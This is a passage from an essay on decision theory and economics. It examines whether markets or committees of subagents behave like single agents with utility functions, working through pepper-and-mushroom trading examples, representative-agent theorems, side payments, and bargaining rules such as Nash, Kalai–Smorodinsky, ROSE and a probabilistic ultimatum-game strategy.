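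3. Suppose it prefers B to A, and A′ is in the same class as A. It must rank B against A′. If it preferred A′ to B, it would also prefer A′ to A, which is impossible within a class. So it prefers B to A′. Similarly, it prefers every option in B's class to A′, because if it preferred A′ to some B′, it would also prefer B to B′.
4. All the preferences between two classes therefore run in the same direction. Since there are no cycles, the classes can be numbered from worst to best, and each option's utility is the number of its class.

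The resulting utility function does not determine whether the system will swap one option for another in the same class. Wentworth and Lorell allow either behavior, and note that a chooser who needs a small incentive to make any trade will decline such swaps in both directions. If the system is allowed to decline these swaps, its preferences over the four original pizzas fit a utility function that puts pepperoni and mushroom in the same class.

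Those pizzas also show that order dimension is not a reliable test for missed gains, although J, in the dialogue, treats an order dimension other than 1 and passing up certain gains as the same failure. The four pizzas have order dimension 2 but no strong incompleteness, because the only gap is between pepperoni and mushroom, and the system ranks the other two pizzas against both. Adding a pizza with extra pepperoni makes the preferences strongly incomplete, so the committee can miss a chance to reach that pizza by way of mushroom. The order dimension is still 2, since the same two members can represent the new preferences.

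### When a refusal counts as a missed gain

In a comment on the dialogue, one reader objected that the argument about peppers and mushrooms needs more assumptions than J states. Someone who has no mushrooms and does not want any cannot trade one for a pepper, and has no reason to give up a pepper for two mushrooms. The commenter illustrated this by replacing the mushrooms with a pound of neutrinos in a box, which would be useless even if someone could get them into the box, and would escape immediately.

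This objection combines two conditions, that someone can carry out the trades and that the chooser wants what is left over. A person who starts with a pepper and no mushrooms can still meet the first condition by reversing the order of the trades. She trades the pepper for two mushrooms, then trades one of them for a pepper. But if she has no use for the remaining mushroom and cannot sell it, she has gained nothing. The neutrinos fail both conditions, since nobody can deliver them and nobody would want them.

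Both trades must also be available. If the second offer never comes, Alice's veto has not deprived her and Bob of a mushroom. If the second offer is only likely, the first trade is a gamble, because it might leave them with an extra pepper and one fewer mushroom.

It is tempting to relax this condition. Suppose the pizza committee holds a pepperoni pizza and could swap it for mushroom, with an even chance of then being offered extra pepperoni for the mushroom pizza. If it plans to take that offer, it will end up either with extra pepperoni, which it prefers to what it has now, or with mushroom, which it does not rank against what it has now. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that keeping the pepperoni pizza is therefore a mistake, since the alternative is better in one case and not worse in the other. Thornley replied that a chooser who always reasoned like this would have cyclic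 preferences. His example, translated into pizzas, has four options whose results depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | mushroom | mushroom |
| Option 2 | mushroom with a slice missing | extra pepperoni |
| Option 3 | pepperoni | pepperoni |
| Option 4 | pepperoni with a slice missing | extra mushroom |

Under the relaxed standard, option 1 beats option 2 because it is better on heads and unranked on tails. Option 2 beats option 3 because it is unranked on heads and better on tails. Likewise, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1, which completes a cycle. A committee that followed this standard to avoid missing gains would therefore be easy to money-pump. Under the safer standard, a gain is certain only if the chooser does at least as well in every case and better in at least one, and "unranked" does not count as "at least as well".

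Thornley compares an agent that misses a gain it could not foresee to a person who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Both would have done better by choosing differently, but neither chose irrationally. Thornley adds that an agent unaware of the missed gain has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan for the future without knowing exactly which trades it will be offered. When someone offers Alice and Bob a pepper for a mushroom, they may not know whether an offer of two mushrooms for a pepper will follow. But if both kinds of offer turn up every few weeks, they can work out that their vetoes leave them with fewer mushrooms.

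## Hidden wealth: the first two-trader example

Wentworth's original reason for thinking that markets lack a utility function was that the trades they accept depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, and prices and totals may not reveal that division. In Soares's dialogue, J makes this argument with a market of two traders. J's numbers contain a mistake, but the argument still holds when the mistake is corrected.

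Alice and Bob each own some peppers and mushrooms and care only about their own. For p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m). The base-100 logarithm of a number is half its base-10 logarithm, so Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms and Bob does the opposite.

An extra pepper adds about 1/(p ln 10) to Alice's utility, and an extra mushroom adds about 1/(m ln 100) = 1/(2m ln 10). A mushroom is therefore worth p/(2m) peppers to her. The same calculation for Bob gives 2p/m. They stop trading when these two values are equal, and the common value is the market price.

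J sets the price at 3 peppers per mushroom. At that price, Alice holds 6 peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds 1.5, so she keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and he keeps one-third. They would keep the same fractions at any other price.

### Checking the published numbers

The dialogue swaps the two ratios, giving 1.5 for Alice and 6 for Bob, because it uses ln(10)/p as the derivative of log₁₀(p) instead of 1/(p ln 10). The error can be spotted without calculus, because Alice cares more about peppers than Bob does and so should hold more peppers per mushroom than he does at any given price.

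J then imagines an outsider who offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Bob has almost nothing, she accepts. If Bob has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Alice has almost nothing, he refuses. J compares the utilities correctly for these holdings, but the price could not be 3 in either market. Alice would value a mushroom at three-quarters of a pepper and Bob would value it at 12 peppers, so they would trade with each other before the outsider arrived.

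With the right ratios, both traders reject the offer, because it gives 2.5 peppers per mushroom when the market price is 3. Anyone who wanted fewer mushrooms could already have sold them at the market price.

A larger payment fixes the example. The corrected figures and the further examples built on them are not in the dialogue. Suppose again that one trader owns nearly everything, and that the outsider wants 10,000 mushrooms.

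| | Peppers | Mushrooms | Least the rich trader will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is rich | 120,000 | 20,000 | about 49,700 peppers |
| Bob is rich | 30,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 peppers |

The sale would halve the rich trader's mushrooms. If Alice is rich, she needs √2 times as many peppers as before to make up for this, or about 169,700 in total, because peppers count double for her. If Bob is rich, he needs four times as many, or 120,000 in total, because mushrooms count double for him. An offer of 60,000 peppers therefore succeeds if Alice is rich and fails if Bob is, although the price is 3 peppers per mushroom in both markets. The poor trader, with one mushroom and a few peppers, has too little to change either result.

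### The same goods with different owners

An outsider who could count the goods could still tell these two markets apart, because one has four times as many peppers as the other. To remove that clue, suppose that Alice and Bob together always have 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms, and let s be Alice's share of their combined wealth.

Peppers make up two-thirds of Alice's wealth and one-third of Bob's. If Alice holds a share s of the total wealth, peppers make up (1 + s)/3 of the total and mushrooms make up the other (2 − s)/3. There are equal numbers of each, so a mushroom is worth (2 − s)/(1 + s) peppers. That is about half a pepper if Alice owns nearly everything and about 2 peppers if Bob does.

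Now an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. The market accepts if Alice is rich and refuses if Bob is rich. If the outsider offers one mushroom for one pepper instead, the answers switch. A utility function that depends only on the totals would have to rank 61 peppers and 59 mushrooms both above and below 60 of each.

In this example the price gives the owner away. With only Alice and Bob in the market, anyone who knows both the price and the totals can work out how they divide the wealth. A third trader makes this impossible. Suppose Carol gives peppers and mushrooms equal weight, and consider two ways in which the three of them might own 60 of each good:

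| | Carol owns nearly everything | Alice and Bob own nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Carol has 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms | Alice has 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms; Bob has 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms |
| Price of a mushroom | 1 pepper | 1 pepper |
| Least the market will accept for 30 mushrooms | 60 peppers | about 68 peppers |

Carol needs twice as many peppers to make up for losing half her mushrooms. Alice and Bob need slightly more, even if they divide what remains in the best possible way. Carol therefore accepts an offer of 65 peppers, while Alice and Bob refuse it. The price and the totals are the same in both cases, so the outsider can't explain the difference from what they can see.

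### Starting from equal wealth

All these examples start with an unequal distribution of wealth. Soares concedes this about J's example in a footnote. He mentions a rumour that other examples avoid unequal starting wealth if the utilities are not logarithmic, but says he has not constructed one and asks for a simple case. Wentworth had told him that the point mattered in practice. If only the initial distribution mattered, an outsider could learn it once and then predict everything the market did.

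Logarithmic utilities are enough. Suppose Alice and Bob begin with equal wealth and can trade any amount with the outside world at the current price. Each time the price changes, Alice rebalances to keep two-thirds of her wealth in peppers, and Bob rebalances to keep one-third of his in peppers. The price of a pepper, measured in mushrooms, goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and back to 1.

| Price of a pepper | Alice | Bob | Market total |
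|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 peppers, 18 mushrooms | 18 peppers, 36 mushrooms | 54 peppers, 54 mushrooms |
| 2 | 30 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 12 peppers, 48 mushrooms | 42 peppers, 78 mushrooms |
| 4 | 25 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 8 peppers, 64 mushrooms | 33 peppers, 114 mushrooms |
| 1 | 50 peppers, 25 mushrooms | 24 peppers, 48 mushrooms | 74 peppers, 73 mushrooms |

Valued in mushrooms, Alice's wealth grows from 54 to 75, a factor of 25/18, and Bob's from 54 to 72, a factor of 4/3. The price has returned to its starting value, but the market no longer holds equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms.

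This alone does not prove path dependence, because the market is now richer, and a single person might also want a slightly different mix after getting richer. So suppose the price goes through the same values in another order, from 1 to 4 to 2 and back to 1. This time Alice ends with 72 mushrooms' worth of goods and Bob with 75, and together they hold 73 peppers and 74 mushrooms.

Both histories have the same start, the same final price and the same final wealth of 147, but their final holdings differ. The market is not indifferent between these holdings, because after either history it would refuse to exchange its own for the other's, even with an extra hundredth of a pepper added. This is the kind of example Filan needed when he asked Wentworth for a numerical example of Wentworth's claim about Apple and Google shares.

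The example assumes that Alice and Bob respond to each price as it comes. If they knew that peppers were about to double in price, both would buy as many as they could. But different tastes and some uncertainty about prices are enough for wealth to move between them, even if neither is foolish.

Path dependence can also look like learning. Wentworth pointed out in a comment that with logarithmic utilities, one can sometimes treat the distribution of wealth as a probability distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal amounts of money and bet all of it on tomorrow's weather. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 and Bob thinks it is 1/3. With logarithmic utilities, each splits their money between rain and no rain in proportion to their own probabilities, so the market's odds imply a 1/2 chance of rain.

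If it rains, Alice ends up with two-thirds of the money. The next day's odds then imply a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. A single person who began by giving Alice's and Bob's views equal credence, then updated on the rain by the rules of probability, would also arrive at 5/9. Here, the market's hidden wealth is what that person has learned. This interpretation fits the peppers and mushrooms less easily because the order of the prices mattered there, whereas a person would learn the same thing from rain followed by sun as from sun followed by rain.

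### Economists on the representative agent

Long before Wentworth, economists had asked when a whole market behaves like one consumer. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) credits Giovanni Antonelli in 1886 and W. M. Gorman in 1953 with the basic impossibility results. A representative consumer that works for all prices and all individual budgets exists only under very strict conditions.

Gorman's condition concerns Engel curves, which describe how a person's purchases change with income while prices stay fixed. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) put it, market demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. It then makes no difference who receives an extra dollar, because anyone would spend it the same way.

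Alice's and Bob's Engel curves are straight but have different slopes. When a pepper costs one mushroom, Alice puts two-thirds of any extra wealth into peppers and Bob puts in one-third. Moving 3 units of wealth from Bob to Alice therefore makes the market hold one more pepper and one fewer mushroom. The two price histories produce exactly this difference, since Alice ended with 75 units after one and 72 after the other.

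A representative can exist under weaker conditions if the distribution of income never changes. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that if everyone has homothetic preferences and a fixed share of total income, a single consumer's demand will match the market's at every price. Preferences are homothetic if a person who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Michael Jerison later proved a converse, that fixed income shares are not enough without homothetic preferences. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) build on Eisenberg's result in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*.

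When Alice and Bob have equal incomes, this single consumer has Carol's tastes. If Alice's share of their total income rises, the consumer becomes keener on peppers. So at any moment the market's demand looks like one person's, but trading can change that person's tastes. Those tastes may also resemble nobody's in the market. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give the example of people who each want only one good and have a fixed budget. Together they buy like a consumer who wants some of everything and spends a fixed fraction of her income on each good.

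Even with equal incomes, Carol's preferences do not reliably predict which offers Alice and Bob will accept. Carol would give up 30 of the 60 mushrooms for 65 peppers, but Alice and Bob would not. If they made that trade and then divided the goods so that they again had equal wealth at the new prices, Alice would gain and Bob would lose. Their combined demand matches Carol's because each of them spends half the income, regardless of who is worse off. Alice and Bob can each veto a trade that would make them worse off, so they can reject a trade that Carol would accept.

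Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a more extreme example by Jerison. Two people have fixed shares of total income and tastes not far from Alice's and Bob's. Their representative makes the same choices as the two of them combined, but it prefers one situation to another when both of them prefer the other. Kirman uses this to argue that economists should not judge a policy by whether the representative likes it.

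A group's total demand does not always show whether a price change helped or hurt the group, or by how much. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, a group with a total income of 3 always spends 1 on one good and 2 on another. A tariff then changes the prices of the two goods from 1 and 64 to 32 and 32. If everyone has the same tastes, the change is as bad for the group as losing half its income. But the group would buy the same amounts if it consisted of one person who spends her income of 1 on the first good and another who spends his income of 2 on the second. In that case, she loses the equivalent of 31/32 and he gains the equivalent of 2, so their total gain is 33/32. (The paper prints 63/32, but its own formula gives 33/32.)

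Fixed incomes are in any case unrealistic for traders, whose wealth depends on the prices of what they own. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies in which people trade the goods they start with. Kirman explains that only three properties of an individual's demand are sure to carry over to the market. These concern excess demand, which is what people want to hold minus what they have:

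- It varies continuously with prices.
- Its total value at those prices is zero.
- It depends only on relative prices.

Any pattern with these three properties can come from some economy of textbook consumers, at least if no price is too close to zero. The theorem therefore allows a market to choose one bundle when another was available, and later choose the other when the first was available, which no textbook consumer would do. Alice and Bob did this when they held 74 peppers and 73 mushrooms after one price history, and 73 peppers and 74 mushrooms after the other, when either bundle would have cost 147.

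The trouble can remain even when people are very similar. Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that people with identical preferences and slightly different incomes, however small the difference, can still produce any pattern of excess demand that the three properties allow. Their preferences are not homothetic, so a rich person and a slightly less rich one spend additional income differently. Kirman is more hopeful about large differences between people, which can sometimes smooth out a market's demand. But a market's demand can be regular even when no single person's tastes would explain it.

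### Whether anyone had proved Wentworth's claim

Thomas Kwa, commenting on Wentworth's 2019 essay, questioned whether economists had established the claim Wentworth cited them for. Kwa and Ryan Kidd had searched the literature on representative agents. They found one paper proving that a market's utility function could not take a certain restricted form, but no general proof that markets lack a utility function. A bounty had not produced one either. Kwa thought Wentworth's version was an original result that was easy enough to show informally, but that nobody had properly written down.

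The best-known modern paper with "non-existence" in its title does fit his description of a restricted result. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, describe each person's utility by a function V(x; a), where x is what the person consumes and a is a characteristic such as aversion to risk. A representative exists if, for some weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and some characteristic ā,

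Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ xᵢ; ā)

for every way of distributing the goods. In words, the average of everyone's utilities must equal the representative's utility from the average bundle. Jackson and Yariv prove that this requires V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), so an extra unit must be worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. Logarithmic utilities fail, as do most of the functions that economists use.

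The condition is hard to meet even for people with the same utility function. Suppose two people both have utility √x, and one has 1 unit while the other has 9. Their average utility is 2, but someone with the average holding of 5 units would have a utility of about 2.24. Under Gorman's condition, two people with identical homothetic preferences have a representative, because moving income between them doesn't change what they buy in total. Jackson and Yariv ask for a representative whose utility also measures the group's average welfare, which depends on how evenly people share the goods.

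Their representative must also come from the same family of utility functions as the people it represents. This matters when everyone consumes the same thing, such as a public park. A weighted average of the members' utilities is then a perfectly good utility function for the group, but usually has a different form from theirs. Someone who proves that no representative of a given form exists has not proved that the group has no utility function at all. (Jackson and Yariv place the theorem in the line of their earlier work on groups that reverse their plans over time.)

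Kwa's verdict is less fair to Gorman, whose theorem does not depend on any particular family of functions. If Engel curves differ in slope, market demand cannot be determined from prices and total income alone, whatever utility function is assumed. But Gorman considered all possible distributions of income, not just those that trading could produce. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu let prices change people's wealth but kept everyone's initial goods fixed, so their theorem does not cover a market where past trades have changed what people own. *On aggregation and representative agent equilibria* (Jarrow and Larsson, 2018) studies when a representative agent exists in markets with trading constraints and differing beliefs, but we cannot tell from conditions for existence how often real markets fail to meet them.

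Wentworth wrote that a market "does not have a utility function in general". If this means that some markets have no utility function over their total holdings, Alice's and Bob's two price histories are enough to prove it, and anyone can check them by hand. Proving that nearly all real markets lack one would require showing that differences in taste and shifts in wealth are large enough to matter in nearly all of them. None of these theorems shows this, so Kwa's complaint is valid if Wentworth meant the stronger claim.

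### Totals or allocations

Soares doesn't dispute that a market's choices depend on who is rich. He replies, as N, that J is looking at the wrong set of outcomes. He says nobody claimed that people with preferences over peppers and mushrooms must combine into an agent with preferences over the totals. He expects the market's preferences to be over allocations, which specify what each person has, so a market can reasonably distinguish between Alice selling 10,000 mushrooms and Bob selling them. On this view, the market seems to have a hidden state only because the outsider's description omits the owners' names.

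J accepts this immediately. Wentworth had used the same reasoning in 2019 for a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He split "New York" into two states, one for each route, which removed the inconsistency. Similarly, Alice holding 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms is a different outcome from Bob holding them, so a market can treat the two differently without being inconsistent.

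Splitting outcomes finely enough would make any behaviour look consistent, but Soares stops well short of that. Traders care about what they own, and an outsider who knows an allocation and the traders' tastes can predict which offers they will accept. A market that paid to move from one allocation to another and back again would still have cyclic preferences under his description. (The veto rules this out, by the proof given earlier about Pareto improvements.)

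A harder question is whether a market can choose between allocations at all. One commenter objected that the line between a system's internal and external state is somewhat arbitrary, because it marks only the limit of what outsiders can observe. Wentworth replied that outsiders can largely see how a market's wealth is distributed, so the distinction does not depend on observation. In his view, a variable is external if somebody can offer the system a choice about it, and a market cannot choose its own wealth distribution even in principle, because its traders never spontaneously give their wealth to one another. On that view, Soares's example gives the market preferences over something it cannot choose.

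Markets usually work this way, but other groups do decide who gets what. In 1956, Paul Samuelson considered a household whose members redistribute income to maximise the welfare of the whole. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev note that such a household behaves like a single representative consumer under mild assumptions. According to *Empirical Welfare Economics*, economists turned to cases like this, where an efficient rule sets the distribution of income, because the impossibility results for arbitrary budgets were discouraging. The theorems are therefore compatible with Soares's view that capable traders could act as one agent, if they find a way to move wealth among themselves.

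Soares's reply does establish that the logarithmic example shows only that a market may have no utility function over its total holdings, not that it has none over allocations. J can use the traders' vetoes to argue the second claim. Alice would veto a move from an allocation in which she owns nearly everything to one in which Bob does, and Bob would veto the reverse, even if the first allocation gave Alice one more pepper. The market's preferences over allocations are therefore strongly incomplete. J's next example specifies what each person gives up and receives in each trade.

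## Trades that one trader vetoes: side payments and how to split the gain

J's second example consists of two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Each cares only about their own goods, so Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. Together, the trades would have given Alice 2 more peppers and left Bob's goods unchanged, so the vetoes prevented a certain gain. J concludes that a group of agents does not itself form an agent, even if one describes outcomes by who owns what.

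N denies this. He says that in real life Alice and Bob would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each 1 pepper richer. Her gift is a side payment, a transfer between members that is not part of the trade on offer and need not follow market prices. J calls the route for such payments a side channel.

### Why one trade can be better than two

At the price in J's first example, 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice and Bob can do better than N suggests.

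| | Alice | Bob | Worth to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms | +5 peppers |
| Second trade | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms | −3 peppers |
| Both trades | +2 peppers | no change | +2 peppers |

If Alice and Bob take the first trade and refuse the second, they can share a gain worth 5 peppers instead of 2. To check this with J's logarithmic utilities, suppose Alice owns 600 peppers and 100 mushrooms and Bob owns 300 peppers and 200 mushrooms, so a mushroom is worth 3 peppers to both of them. They accept the first trade, and Bob pays Alice 3½ peppers. She ends up 2½ peppers ahead. He has 2 more mushrooms and 3½ fewer peppers, which is worth about 2½ peppers to him. N's plan would have given them 1 pepper each.

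They could not reach N's result one trade at a time, either. The second trade gives Alice 3 peppers and takes about 6 peppers' worth of mushrooms from Bob, so she could never compensate him enough to accept it. At this price, they would take both trades only if the outsider refused to offer them separately.

Which trades Alice and Bob choose depends on how many peppers a mushroom is worth. If it is worth r peppers, the first trade is worth 2r − 1 peppers to the pair and the second is worth 3 − 2r, provided the trades are small compared with what they own. Both trades are worth making if r is between ½ and 1½. If r is higher, only the first is, and if r is lower, only the second is. The two values add up to 2, so at least one is positive. Alice and Bob will therefore never refuse both trades if they can make side payments.

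N's general claim still holds after this correction, because he adds that the traders might do something else that is at least as good for both of them. The claim is even easier to defend now, because Alice and Bob can accept the first trade on its own merits, without knowing whether a second offer is coming.

### How much the example rules out

Bob has to give Alice peppers in return for only her consent, or at least trade with her at a very generous price. Trading at the market price would not make up for a pepper she has lost, because she already holds the mix of goods she wants at that price. J points out that N's answer depends on such generous payments, and N replies that the traders would try hard to set up a way to make them.

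In *Why Subagents?*, traders can already rearrange their goods in response to an offer, and they accept it if any rearrangement leaves nobody worse off. In J's first trade, the market gives up 1 pepper and receives 2 mushrooms. Alice could supply the pepper, and she and Bob could take one mushroom each. Alice would then get a mushroom worth 3 peppers for 1 pepper, and Bob would get a mushroom without giving anything up, so the market accepts the trade under the 2019 rule.

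J's counterexample therefore works only because the offer fixes what each trader gains and loses, which prevents them from rearranging the goods. Most offers in a real market don't fix this. If someone offered 2 mushrooms for a pepper to anyone who wanted them, Alice would take the deal herself.

Some decisions fix who is harmed and who benefits. A dam might flood Alice's field and water Bob's, and trading can't change which field is flooded. But Bob can still pay Alice for her field, so her veto blocks a worthwhile project only if he has no way to pay her.

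Wentworth's claim that traders never simply give away their wealth still holds, because Bob gets something for his peppers. Alice would still veto a plain gift to Bob, so side payments do not fill every gap in the pair's preferences. (Whether such a pair has a single utility function is a further question.)

Side payments also require something that members own separately. When Alice and Bob shared a larder, they had nothing to pay each other with, because every pepper and mushroom belonged to both. The trade of a pepper for two mushrooms raised Alice's utility by 5 and lowered Bob's by 1. If each had their own money, and a dollar was worth one unit of utility to either of them, Alice could pay Bob $3 to allow the trade, and both would gain 2 units. They may still fail to agree on an amount if Bob can hide how much the trade lowers his utility.

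### Dividing two peppers

J also objects that Alice's and Bob's utilities have no common scale, so he does not see how they could choose between offers without relying on an arbitrary scale.

Suppose the outsider offers the two trades only as a package, so that Alice and Bob have 2 peppers to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. Alice keeps *x* peppers and Bob gets 2 − *x*. Each pepper adds *a* to Alice's utility and *b* to Bob's.

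- If they maximise the total, ax + b(2 − x), both peppers go to whoever has the larger number.
- If they equalise their gains, they set ax = b(2 − x). When a and b are both 1, each gets 1 pepper. Tripling all of Bob's utilities makes b equal to 3, and Alice now gets 1½ peppers and Bob ½, although Bob's tastes are the same as before.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, offered a way out. His rule multiplies the two people's gains over what they would have without a deal, and picks the agreement with the largest product. Here the product is

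ax × b(2 − x) = ab × [1 − (x − 1)²],

which is largest when x = 1, whatever a and b are. Changing the zero point of either scale makes no difference, because only gains count. So Alice and Bob get 1 pepper each, and neither needs to know how a unit of Alice's utility compares with a unit of Bob's.

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions, and it is the only rule that meets them all. The agreement should leave no room for both people to do better. Rescaling either person's utility should not change which agreement is chosen. Two people in identical positions should gain equally. If some options are removed but the chosen agreement is still available, it should still be chosen. Nash's model also assumes that the two people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

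The last of Nash's four conditions has been controversial. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to exactly one solution. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could have hoped to gain. In a footnote about dividing a sum of money, Soares suggests giving each person a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals. With 2 peppers and utilities proportional to peppers, all three rules give each person 1 pepper.

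They disagree once we change Bob's tastes. Suppose Alice's utility is still proportional to her peppers, but Bob's utility from y peppers is √y. He would rather have 1 pepper for certain than toss a coin for 2 peppers or none.

| Rule | Alice's peppers | Bob's peppers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Halfway between best and worst | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying Bob's utility by 10 would change none of these figures. But the halfway rule leaves half a pepper unclaimed. Bob's best deal is worth √2 to him and his worst is worth 0, and half a pepper is enough to give him half of √2. The halfway rule gives each person the same expected utility as tossing a coin for everything, so it works better as a minimum that any sensible agreement should exceed.

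J's objection therefore fails for a single bargain, since Alice and Bob can choose a split without comparing their utilities. But several rules would let them do this, and in this example Alice would argue for Nash's and Bob for Kalai and Smorodinsky's. N accepts that utility functions alone do not determine the split and says that one also needs to know what each person considers fair. He hopes that some solutions are natural enough for this to be a small extra requirement.

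Repeated bargaining may also bring back the need to compare utilities between people. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) proved that any solution that meets four conditions, one of which concerns sequences of bargains, must equalise the two people's gains on some pair of utility scales. To use such a solution, Alice and Bob would need an exchange rate between their utilities, which Nash's rule doesn't require.

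### Threats and the ROSE value

Nash's rule measures gains from what happens if there is no deal, so a person can get more by threatening to make that outcome worse for the other. Suppose Bob can destroy one of Alice's own peppers if they fail to agree. If she gets x of the two peppers on the table, her gain from a deal is now x + 1, and the product (x + 1)(2 − x) is largest when x = ½. Bob gets 1½ peppers instead of 1, without destroying anything. If he could destroy two of her peppers, he would get both peppers on the table.

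In 2022 a researcher who writes as Diffractor proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), a rule that gives threats less influence. When two people bargain over a fixed set of deals, each starts from the best deal for themselves that the other would accept. They then make equal concessions, measured at the rate at which they could exchange small amounts of utility at the final agreement.

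When Alice and Bob divide 2 peppers under the ROSE rule, the best deal for each is 2 peppers, and each gives up 1. Bob's threat to destroy one of Alice's peppers changes nothing, because the best deal either could get from the 2 peppers stays the same. If Bob's utility is √y, he gets 8/9 of a pepper and Alice gets 10/9, which is more than he would get under any of the three rules in the table. Both people always do at least as well as they would expect from a coin toss over who gets their way. But some bargains have several ROSE solutions, and the two people then have to bargain over which one to use.

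Diffractor's rule also covers cases where people choose actions and can pay each other. A hypothetical coin toss decides who goes first. The first person commits to an action and pays the second just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together. The second person then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first person what she would have had, and keeps the rest. Each person's share is the average of what they get in the two orders.

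We can apply this to J's first trade at a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, treating approval and veto as the only actions. If Bob goes first, he approves the trade and pays Alice 1 pepper to do the same. If Alice goes first, she gains nothing by approving, because Bob would then approve without paying her. So she vetoes, and Bob offers her 1 pepper to change her mind. In both cases Alice breaks even and Bob keeps the whole gain of 5. Under Nash's rule, each would gain 2½.

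This result depends heavily on how we describe Alice's veto. If she can veto the whole deal, including the size of Bob's payment, the ROSE value also gives each of them 2½. Diffractor uses this version for an object worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, and puts the fair price at $9. But one reader raised the case of a baker who can only hand over a finished loaf or throw it away. He would get a cent for it under the rule, so he should agree on a price before buying the flour.

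Diffractor acknowledges that threats still have some effect. Suppose Bob can commit to destroying 4 of Alice's peppers if she vetoes the first trade. When he goes first, he no longer needs to compensate her, so she loses a pepper. She still loses nothing when she goes first, so her average loss from the threat is half a pepper. But threatening to destroy 400 peppers would gain Bob no more than threatening to destroy 4, whereas under Nash's rule a bigger threat would gain him more until Alice had nothing left to concede.

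### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

When N says that traders need to know what the others consider fair, he refers to dath ilan, a fictional world in Yudkowsky's stories whose people are unusually good at coordinating. They customarily reject an unfair offer with a probability that depends on how unfair it is. Yudkowsky (2016) explains the idea in *Ultimatum Game* using a standard experiment. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or refuses the division. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

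The game is a simple model of any bargain without a market price. Yudkowsky's example is a used car that is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and a buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 offers the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain. Alice and Bob face the same problem of splitting a gain when they negotiate side payments.

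Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her $1. If she refuses everything below $5, she and a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair will both get nothing. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from any low offer, because he would keep 10 − q dollars with probability 5/(10 − q). The exponent makes low offers slightly worse for him than fair ones. For example, the responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83 per cent of the time, so the proposer expects just under $5 and the responder about $3.30.

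The same rule works for peppers. Suppose Bob thinks that he and Alice should each get 1 pepper from the package, and Alice offers him half a pepper. He agrees with a probability just under 2/3. She expects just under 1 pepper, so she would have done slightly better by offering him a whole one. She has to make the offer before Bob approves the package, because he can't veto it afterwards.

People in experiments also reject low offers, and do so much more often than Yudkowsky's rule recommends. The table's acceptance rates for people are from the experimental literature, as quoted by Yudkowsky.

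| Offer to the responder | People who accept | Proposer's average gain | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average gain under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

A proposer facing these people does best by offering $5, as he would under the rule. But responders who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check their first answer, accept about 92 per cent of $4 offers, so a proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and only $4.95 by offering them $5.

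People are also far more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. This makes sense if they refuse low offers to discourage people from choosing to make them, but not if they simply dislike unequal outcomes.

Yudkowsky suggests that harsh refusals may be reasonable in a population where some responders accept almost anything. A proposer might offer $3 hoping to meet one of them, so the other responders need to make that gamble unprofitable. He acknowledges that nobody has derived his rule from more basic principles of rational choice. The rule takes an idea of fairness as given and shows how to defend it.

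### When traders disagree about what is fair

Alice might think she deserves 1.2 of the 2 peppers, because the first trade puts her pepper at risk. Bob thinks they should get 1 each. Alice offers him 0.8, which she sincerely thinks is fair, and he accepts with probability just under 5/6. She expects just under 1 pepper and he expects about 0.67, so on average they lose about a third of a pepper between them.

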